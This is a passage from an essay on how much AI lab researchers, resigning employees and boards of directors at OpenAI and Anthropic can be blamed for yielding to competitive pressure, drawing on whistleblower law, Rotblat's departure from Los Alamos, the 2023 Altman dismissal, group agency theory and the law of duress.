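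Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These are personal judgements about slightly different outcomes, and nobody has a method for calculating them. They are still relevant to blame, because a researcher who has published a figure above 10 per cent cannot later say that the danger had not occurred to him. But the figure does not show that his own work adds to the danger. Hubinger's job is to find out whether models are misaligned, whereas Coxon's was to make them more capable.

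Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. In paddo's view, the message was much the same each time, and Coxon's spread because people still inside the labs confirmed it. Planning also helped, as the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. A researcher who resigns publicly is likely to reach an audience closer to Sharma's.

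The effect of the attention is hard to judge. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been working on it. Amodei told CNN that his agreement with Coxon far outweighed his disagreement. The two agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote in his essay of 12 September that pacing did not mean halting training. Security experts interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) wanted tighter oversight rather than panic.

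Speaking out also exposed Coxon to attacks on his motives. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but described him as a long-standing believer in AI doom who timed his warning with the help of an organised network. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't make the warning false, and anyone who wants a warning heard has a reason to arrange publicity. But most researchers have never had strangers examine their past associations, and some would find that harder to bear than losing a bonus.

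Hubinger and Marks probably risked less. Their chief executive signed the same statement about competitive pressure as Hubinger did, and within a week he endorsed most of what Coxon had said. Publicly agreeing with an employer's stated fears takes little firmness, far less than contradicting its account of a particular model would. Hubinger's personal estimate was still useful, because an estimate from the head of the work is harder to dismiss than one from someone who has just left after four months.

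### Named and anonymous signatures

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept the people who knew most about the risks from discussing them. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risk, to set up an anonymous way of reaching boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, signed by name. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

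*Pacing the Frontier* attracted far more people, and most gave their names. A copy of the list from 28 July 2026, the first day, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Of these 1,134 people, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Coxon and Hubinger both signed by name in July. Six weeks later, one of them resigned and the other did not.

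The 267 people who signed anonymously may have had different reasons for doing so. Some may well have feared their managers. Others may have wanted to avoid online harassment or keep a politically awkward opinion from a spouse's employer, and some people simply dislike seeing their names on petitions. The number is therefore not a reliable count of frightened employees. Named signatures don't prove an absence of fear either. At Anthropic, a junior employee was adding her name to a list that already included her chief executive and several founders, and in some teams it may have been more awkward to stay off it. The most frightened people may not have signed at all, because they doubted that the organisers could keep their names secret.

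An anonymous signature can show colleagues that others share their view. In February 2026, when the Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting the company. They argued that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Knowing where colleagues stand probably makes resistance easier, since people in Milgram's experiments refused far more often after two others had refused first. But an anonymous signer takes on almost none of the risk and contributes less than someone whose name makes the claim more credible.

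### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It covers developers who train models above a very high threshold of computing power. They may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against those who do. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and update them monthly. If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover her lawyer's fees.

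The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem.

| What the person does | Protection under SB 53's whistleblower rules |
|---|---|
| A safety tester reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general | Yes |
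| The same tester posts the same facts on X | No |
| A pretraining researcher reports the danger to the attorney general | Probably not, since assessing risk isn't her job |
| An outside contractor who tests models reports it | No |
| A researcher refuses to work on a lawful training run | No |

SB 53 would have done little to protect Coxon, because he worked on pretraining, addressed the public and did not allege a specific danger. The act may well cover Hubinger's job, but it does not cover a post on X. It also doesn't stop a lab from asking departing employees to promise not to criticise the lab in public, as OpenAI did, so long as they can still make the protected reports.

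Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior, and any employee who refuses to take part in one. This helps little when the worrying activity is legal, as training a more powerful model generally is. The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. It has applied to Anthropic since the company's share sale in November, so researchers in any job there would be protected if they reported a belief that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees nationwide. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, is more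 generous because it protects people who go to the public in some circumstances, such as when official channels have failed.

People who comply with confidentiality agreements may still choose their words with those agreements in mind. Ivan Vendrov waited more than three years to describe his few months in a junior role at Anthropic, in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He chose which memories to share partly to respect the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed.

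The gaps matter to the firmness test because the law affects how much a person risks by speaking up. A safety tester who can report to the attorney general with a lawyer's support has a weaker excuse for silence than a contractor who could lose the next assignment the same day. The tester also may not need to go to the press first.

### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Saunders writes that he used to imagine himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s, and he hopes he would have done what Joseph Rotblat did. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 to work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their attempt, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of December. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

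Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. A smaller number agreed with him but feared that leaving would harm their careers.

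Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow work on the bomb, yet hardly anyone would say that he failed to resist. He later spoke publicly and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for decades of work against nuclear weapons, but his decision to leave in 1944 would have been just as firm if he had stayed silent.

His choice was easier than an AI researcher's in one way. He had joined to beat one opponent, Germany, and he learned that it had dropped out of the race. AI researchers can't expect such news, because several competitors really are building the same technology. Saunders draws the lesson that anyone in a race should keep checking how close it is, since by doing so the Allies might have discovered sooner that Germany was far behind.

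Other scientists stayed and objected. In the summer of 1945 Leo Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

### Exit, voice and the careful people who leave

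The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the standard terms for this choice. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the most demanding parents move their children out of a failing school, the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it.

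Applied to AI, this becomes an argument against resigning. The researchers who worry most are the most likely to quit. Their replacements will worry less, and so will the people who speak up at the next meeting about a safety policy. Each resignation may be admirable and still leave the lab more dangerous. Saunders offers some evidence for this when he writes that many, and perhaps all, of the people who spoke against releasing "critical" models at OpenAI have since left.

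The argument that worried researchers should stay is much stronger for some jobs than for others. A careful person in safety testing can catch something that a careless one would miss. In pretraining, the job is to make the next model more capable, and a worried researcher who does it well speeds up development about as much as an unworried one. Her worry makes a difference only if it changes what she does, for instance if she objects, asks for delays or refuses a task. If it never does, the lab loses little caution when she leaves.

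People who leave one lab don't always leave the field. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, so Anthropic gained some of what OpenAI lost. Careful people also join labs from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had worked on the risks of AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's models.

Hirschman also thought that voice works better when the organisation believes its critics might leave. A lab that knows its safety researchers will never leave can acknowledge their concerns without acting on them. In late 2023, OpenAI's staff showed the board how powerful a threat of mass resignation can be when they used one to help bring back their chief executive, though they weren't trying to slow the company's work.

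In September, resigning and speaking out depended on each other. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to say what they thought, and their agreement kept people from dismissing him as a disgruntled former employee. The public might have had no reason to ask if nobody ever resigned. But nobody inside could have confirmed Coxon's account if everyone who shared their fears had left years earlier, so employees can defend staying on these grounds only if they speak.

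### When staying becomes an excuse without end

A researcher can make the same argument for staying however bad the organisation becomes. Hirschman observed that when an organisation can do great harm to everyone, its members may feel more bound to stay the worse it gets, because they believe they are preventing something worse. He had in mind officials who stayed in the US government while privately opposing the Vietnam War. A researcher can likewise count each new danger as a further reason not to leave.

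Zarkesh describes how researchers who think their lab is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so find compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a motive to think badly of the rivals, because the better the rivals look, the weaker the case for their own work. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Coxon, who had been there a much shorter time, told Mills that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Two people who chose to leave are not a fair sample of the staff, and those who stayed may simply have better reasons. But this bias is hard to detect in oneself, so a researcher's confidence that she doesn't have it is weak evidence.

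Saunders suggests that anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. He meant this for labs, but it suits individuals well. A researcher might decide that she will leave if her company releases a model above its own risk threshold, or if managers twice overrule a safety objection without answering it. She could give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI and has less reason to find excuses for her. By naming what would make her resign, she can also show critics that she stays because she thinks she does the most good there, and not just by default.

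She should also be able to name something that would have gone differently without her. Saunders can, because he helped obtain the promise on "critical" models. He left when he no longer trusted the company's leaders, and he thinks leaving is the safest default for anyone who sees bad decisions go uncorrected and cannot hold the people in charge to account. Leaving can protect a researcher's conscience and still be worse for the world than staying, so it is better as a default than as a rule, though the person who stays should have to explain why.

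### What to ask of a senior researcher and a junior one

A senior researcher with several years of vested shares could live comfortably after resigning and would have other offers within weeks. We can ask her to refuse work she thinks is reckless and to say under her own name what she already says privately. If she builds more capable models, believes they are being built too fast, and does not think her presence makes the work safer, we can also ask her to move to other work or leave. She would lose colleagues and a project she cares about, but people leave good jobs for much weaker reasons. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people best able to resist also believe they have the most reason to.

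Even so, not every worried senior researcher must resign. Someone in Hubinger's position can reasonably think that he does more good by testing models from inside the lab, and he has stated his fears as bluntly as anyone who left. But people can still ask him to say honestly what would make him leave.

The position is very different for a junior researcher from abroad on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers. If she loses her job, she generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. Her husband's and children's right to stay usually depends on hers. Being forced out of the country where she has made her life is more than an ordinary commercial hazard, and her role doesn't require unusual courage in facing it. We shouldn't ask her to resign without another job, or to criticise her employer by name.

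She still has some obligations. She should not falsify or hide a test result, even if refusing puts her visa at risk. She can raise concerns with a manager she trusts or through an anonymous channel if the company has one, and she can sign a statement without giving her name. She can also look for another sponsor. An H-1B worker can usually change jobs once the new employer has filed a petition, so her visa excuses her for staying only while she searches seriously, which might take many months. If three years later she has a green card but still has the same worries and the same job, the visa no longer excuses her for staying.

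## Boards: holding the power to stop

A researcher who objects to a training run can withdraw her own work from it, but a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive who ordered it. Boards also approve the largest budgets, contracts and share sales, and they can attach conditions. Directors might release the money for the next run only after outside testers have examined the last model, or forbid a launch until a safety committee has voted. They don't need to read code to do this, but they do need accurate information, and most of it comes from the executives they supervise.

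A firm board also leaves a chief executive who wants to slow down with less of an excuse not to. If the directors have told him they will support him through a bad year, he can't later say they would have replaced him.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before the change. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

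The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that the Foundation shares the power to remove them. The two boards also had almost the same members when the deal was made, which is a bigger weakness because Foundation directors who overruled the company's board would mostly have been overruling themselves. Transformer adds that these directors largely deferred to Altman.

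The Foundation has since appointed at least one board member who is not also a full member of the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also worked for the US government, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share listing in June 2026, but O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not decided when to list.

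### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but no nonprofit controls it. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes them as financially disinterested. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors.

After the November listing, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the shareholders' general vote elects the other three, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of that general vote, and public investors and the other ordinary shareholders share the rest. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure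 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the founders' special share disappears once their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

Amodei therefore cannot say that outside shareholders would vote him out if he slowed down. They can sell their shares, and suppliers have rights under their contracts with Anthropic, but the trust chose most of the directors who could dismiss him.

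The trustees' own powers are less clear. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing excludes daily management and strategy from the trustees' authority. The two accounts are consistent if the trustees act through the directors they choose. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

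A vacancy can weaken this arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted in October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, and that Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three remaining directors had voted to stop a training run and the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had voted to continue, Amodei would have broken the tie.

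Others can also remove the trustees or overrule them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that allows a large enough majority of investors to dismiss the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Bernanke at least has experience making decisions under great pressure. But trustees from outside AI may have to rely on the company to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

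### Whether the law forces directors to put profit first

An executive or director may say that the company's legal duty to its shareholders left them no choice. Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term.

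The statute does not say how much weight each side of this balance should get. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This imaginary person is much easier to satisfy than the person of reasonable firmness. A decision to delay a training run because the model failed its safety tests would almost certainly pass, and a decision to go ahead after careful discussion probably would too.

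In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first decision on these duties, in a dispute over the sale of a public benefit corporation. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must usually seek the best price for its stockholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests instead. If they don't have to accept the highest price when they sell the company, they can hardly have a duty to choose the fastest training schedule.

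"The law made us do it" fails as an excuse at Anthropic and is even weaker at OpenAI, where directors must disregard stockholders' profits in safety decisions. An OpenAI director may still argue that slowing down would let a careless rival take the lead, because that argument concerns the mission, but it has to be judged on its merits.

Delaware law doesn't force directors to stop either. The company's public benefit purpose gives them no duty to members of the public, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balanced the competing interests, so a person endangered by a model can't. It is mostly up to a frontier lab's directors whether they use their freedom to resist pressure, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

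### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board then had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. Shareholders could not remove any of them. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, describes the directors as answering only to themselves, with the task of representing "humanity" instead of investors.

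On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors still would not explain in detail what he had done. Talks failed on Sunday. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

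On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. They said Microsoft had assured every employee of a job. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by the morning, and the number soon passed 700. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

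Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at once, and Altman accepted an investigation. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that what happened inside the boardroom is still contested, though the law firm that later investigated blamed a breakdown in trust. The firm also concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary.

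In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Two executives had brought the directors evidence in October 2023, and the directors feared that Altman would undermine them if he learned what they were considering. Taylor, by then the chair, replied that the review had found that safety concerns did not lead to the dismissal. Toner and McCauley also wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

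Sutskever described his part under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and had relied heavily on Murati for its contents. He testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

### Two readings of the reversal

The board may have given way to pressure that a reasonably firm board would have withstood. OpenAI's founders had designed the board to resist investors, and its outside directors held no shares in the company. If they told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, they had already considered the worst the staff could do. After four days, they reinstated a man they did not trust, without saying they had been wrong about him.

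The letter should not have surprised the directors, since a staff revolt is roughly what one would expect when a board puts its mission ahead of its employees' money. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nobody did anything unlawful to the directors, because employees were free to leave and Microsoft was free to hire them.

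But anyone who reads it this way has to explain what holding out would have achieved. If 700 people had followed Altman to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work at a company with no nonprofit above it. A perfectly brave director could have decided that the settlement was better, since it required an investigation and let one of the directors who had dismissed Altman stay on the board. She would then have been justified in giving way and would not have needed an excuse.

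The other reading is that the board lacked reasons it was ready to state in public. One phrase about candour was not enough to persuade 770 people that their chief executive should be removed, especially when they liked him and he was making them rich. The directors had specific complaints, but Toner did not describe them until Altman had been back for six months. They may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had talked to them, or on legal advice. Those are respectable motives, but the board could have prepared a short statement that revealed no names. It could also have found an interim chief executive who supported the decision, and told Microsoft earlier.

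The second reading explains more of what happened, though the two overlap, since fear of saying too much may also be a failure of nerve. The directors had been firm enough to dismiss a famous chief executive and refuse his return throughout a difficult weekend. By Monday they had few allies left, partly because they had given nobody a reason to take their side. We can't know whether a fuller explanation would have worked, because some of the staff might have signed the letter anyway to protect their shares.

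Fried and Reiter argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can be too firm as well as too weak. They accept the usual complaint that these guardians may do too little, because they gain nothing by resisting founders, investors and employees who own shares. But guardians may also do too much and damage the mission they are supposed to protect, and Fried and Reiter give OpenAI as one example. If the dismissal was a mistake, reversing it was sensible, and the directors' failure was one of judgement.

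The episode is an imperfect precedent for stopping a dangerous training run because the directors were trying to remove an executive they did not trust. They might have kept far more support if they could have shown the staff a failed safety test. Executives announced the training pauses and delays of 2026, so neither company's present board has publicly ordered one against a chief executive's wishes.

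### Whether a group can be firm

Only individual directors can feel fear, though people say that OpenAI's board "lost its nerve". The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that corporations are not morally responsible for anything, because the intentions and bodily movements that make up a corporate act belong to its members. If he is right, we should ask how Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever each behaved. Sutskever voted for the dismissal on Friday and signed the letter against it on Monday, while the other three held out longer.

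Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently, and a well-organised group can do this. They also argue that a group's view is not simply the sum of its members' views. Suppose that three directors agree to pause a training run only if the model is dangerous and a pause would reduce the danger:

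| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a pause help? | Should we pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes on the first two questions and accepts what follows from them, it will pause, although two of its three members oppose a pause. If it votes only on the last question, it will continue, although most members think the model is dangerous and most think a pause would help. List and Pettit proved that no rule that treats all directors and all questions alike can turn every set of consistent individual opinions into a consistent group opinion. The group needs a procedure to settle such conflicts, and its decision can then differ from what most of its members want.

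List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and get evidence about that choice, and controls which option it takes. A frontier lab's board can meet all three conditions. List and Pettit worry that if we blamed only individuals, nobody might be answerable for serious harm. They discuss the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual was convicted.

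Their account is more useful for judging boards. It doesn't show that a board can feel pressure, but we can see whether a board resisted without knowing what it felt. A board of brave people may still be weak if its chief executive can break ties, or if it has never agreed what would make it stop a training run. Directors of ordinary courage may do better if they have written down their threshold for stopping, have their own lawyers, and know what they will tell the staff. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety and security, which would make some directors responsible for preparing for a decision to stop.

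Velasquez's view is still a useful warning, because directors may excuse themselves by saying "the board decided", just as executives excuse themselves by citing competition. But blaming a group doesn't reduce the blame its members deserve, or vice versa. We can hold OpenAI's board responsible for failing to prepare and still ask what each director did to prepare it.

### What a lone dissenter owes

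Suppose six of seven directors want to release a model that has failed a security test, and the seventh thinks this is reckless. She cannot stop the release, but she can ask for the full test results, argue her case, and vote no with her reasons in the minutes. She owes at least this much, because the burden on her is small and the minutes will show a later investigator that the board heard the objection. If she votes no without explanation or avoids the meeting, her colleagues have no argument to answer.

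She should also tell anyone with the power to act. At Anthropic she could go to the trustees, who can replace most of the board. At OpenAI she could go to the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release.

A director on a seven-member board doesn't have to resign over every lost vote. Her vote matters when the others are divided, and she may persuade two colleagues next time. But her presence also reassures outsiders, particularly if the company appointed her because of her reputation for caution. If her colleagues keep overruling her on serious dangers without answering her arguments, those outsiders are relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. She should then leave, or at least tell them so.

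A director who resigns from the board of a listed company can force it to explain why. Under US securities rules, if she resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must generally disclose the disagreement within four business days. It must also publish any letter she has sent about it. In 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard because investigators working for its chair had been tracing directors' telephone calls. The company announced his departure without giving the reason. Perkins pressed for a correction, and the affair became public that September. Regulators later found that Hewlett-Packard had broken the disclosure rule.

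This rule has applied to Anthropic since its listing, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is still private. A director who left OpenAI over a safety dispute would have to decide for herself how much to reveal. She must keep proper confidences, such as the details of a security flaw or the name of an employee who came to her privately, but she can still say that she left because the board approved a release she considered unsafe. If she cites "other commitments" instead, she helps conceal the danger.

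### Directors with less to lose

An outside director usually has another career. David Vélez runs the bank Nubank and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of their appointments to both of OpenAI's boards. Neither depends on OpenAI for a living. A director in that position risks losing some friendships and a prestigious seat, and perhaps being sued, though companies normally insure their directors against the cost of lawsuits.

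A director with less to lose has a weaker excuse for yielding to pressure, as does a wealthy executive, but neither circumstance raises the standard of firmness. An independent director's role does raise it, at least when the pressure comes from an angry chief executive or a falling share price, because she is there largely to withstand such pressure.

A director's ignorance may be a better excuse. She might attend only a few board meetings a year and see only what management chooses to show her. If executives hide a bad result, she has not given in to anyone by approving the launch. But she can insist on hearing directly from the people who run the tests, and if she never asks, her ignorance will not excuse her for long.

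It is risky to give great power to people who will suffer little if they misuse it. A director with no shares and a good job elsewhere can vote to shut down a company and still be comfortable while thousands of employees look for work. This risk is a reason to demand evidence and careful preparation from her before she acts, but it doesn't justify approving a run that she believes is dangerous.

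## Partial excuse and what is owed after giving way

A director who lets a reckless training run go ahead because her colleagues insist may fall just short of reasonable firmness, or far short of it. The legal defence of duress makes no allowance for the difference. The jury either accepts the defence and acquits, or convicts the defendant of the same crime as someone who was under no pressure.

Moral blame can come in degrees. Suppose two accountants sign false accounts. One refuses for two months and gives in only when his employer threatens to cancel the insurance that pays for his daughter's treatment. The other signs as soon as his manager looks annoyed. Perhaps a person of reasonable firmness would have refused in both positions, but most people would blame the second accountant much more. The first has a partial excuse, which lowers blame without removing it.

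The philosopher David Brink argues in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021) that responsibility comes in degrees because people's capacities and opportunities do. The legal scholar Stephen Morse has proposed a verdict of "guilty but partially responsible", though he was thinking mainly of defendants whose reasoning was impaired. Courts have a practical reason to be wary of such a verdict, since most offenders were under some kind of pressure and juries would have to argue about how responsible each one was. Someone judging a lab leader doesn't have to return a verdict, and can say that the pressure makes him less to blame.

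### Degrees of blame in English and American law

English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, but it has a partial defence called loss of control. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, this defence reduces murder to manslaughter, so the judge no longer has to impose a life sentence. The defendant must have lost self-control because she feared serious violence, or because of extremely grave words or conduct that gave her a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The defence also requires that a person of her sex and age, with "a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint" and in her circumstances, might have reacted in the same or a similar way.

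This imagined person closely resembles the person of reasonable firmness, and here too the jury must ignore a defendant's unusually short temper. But a defendant who meets the duress standard is acquitted, while one who meets the loss-of-control standard is still guilty of manslaughter. Lab leaders don't approve training runs in an outburst, so the defence has no parallel in their work. But it shows that an understandable reaction to pressure can reduce the blame for a very serious wrong while leaving much of it.

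Until it was deleted, section 5K2.12 of the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines let federal judges go below the recommended sentence if "serious coercion, blackmail or duress" had led the defendant to commit the crime but fell short of a full defence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) preserves the wording. The size of the reduction depended on how reasonable the defendant's actions were, how proportionate they were to the pressure, and how much less harmful they would have been if the facts had been as he believed. A threat of substantial property damage or a natural emergency could be enough, although neither supports a full defence under the Model Penal Code's duress section. But the rule ended with an exclusion: "economic pressures upon a trade or business do not warrant a downward departure".

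The Commission deleted the section in its 2025 amendments, effective 1 November, as part of a general removal of such provisions. It intended the change not to affect outcomes, and judges can still consider the same facts when they decide whether to go outside the recommended range. The deletion also removed the express exclusion of economic pressure, but nothing suggests that the Commission wanted more leniency for struggling businesses.

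Under the old rule, a chief executive would have got no reduction for pressure from competitors, investors or falling revenue. An appeals court opinion on FindLaw describes economic hardship as a forbidden ground for leniency under an earlier version of the section. This strictness makes sense for fraud, because people often commit it when they are short of money, so a large share of them would qualify for a reduction. But it seems too strict as a rule about blame. A shopkeeper who underpays his tax to avoid bankruptcy acts less badly than one who does it to buy a boat. Commercial pressure can therefore lower a lab leader's blame a little, but by less as the harm he risks gets worse.

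Even a partial excuse requires that the pressure caused the act. CounselStack's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for a Downward Departure* concerns a 23-year-old woman in Maine who stole $47,000 from her employer and said that her addicted husband and his drug dealer had coerced her. The judge accepted that her life had been hard but refused to reduce her sentence, because she had not shown that coercion caused the theft. A lab leader who would have raced anyway, out of ambition or hope for what AI can do, could not claim this excuse either.

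Another deleted section allowed a shorter sentence for people who broke the law to prevent what they saw as a greater harm, but only if the circumstances greatly weakened society's interest in punishing them. Someone who gave defence secrets to a hostile power because he thought his government's policies were misguided would get no reduction, however sincere he was. By the same reasoning, sincerity alone does little to excuse a leader who wrongly thinks racing is the lesser evil.

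Judging blame by degree is also fairer to founders. The Model Penal Code denies the whole defence to someone who recklessly exposed himself to the threat, but someone judging a founder morally can reduce his excuse according to how much he did to create the race.

### The escaped prisoners in United States v. Bailey

On 26 August 1976, Clifford Bailey and three other federal prisoners escaped through a window of the District of Columbia jail. The authorities recaptured them one to three and a half months later. Three of the men were tried together, and their case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. They said inmates, and occasionally guards, set fire to rubbish in the jail, and smoke collected in the badly ventilated cellblock. Bailey and another man said guards had beaten them and threatened to kill them. Ralph Walker said he had epilepsy and had not received proper treatment.

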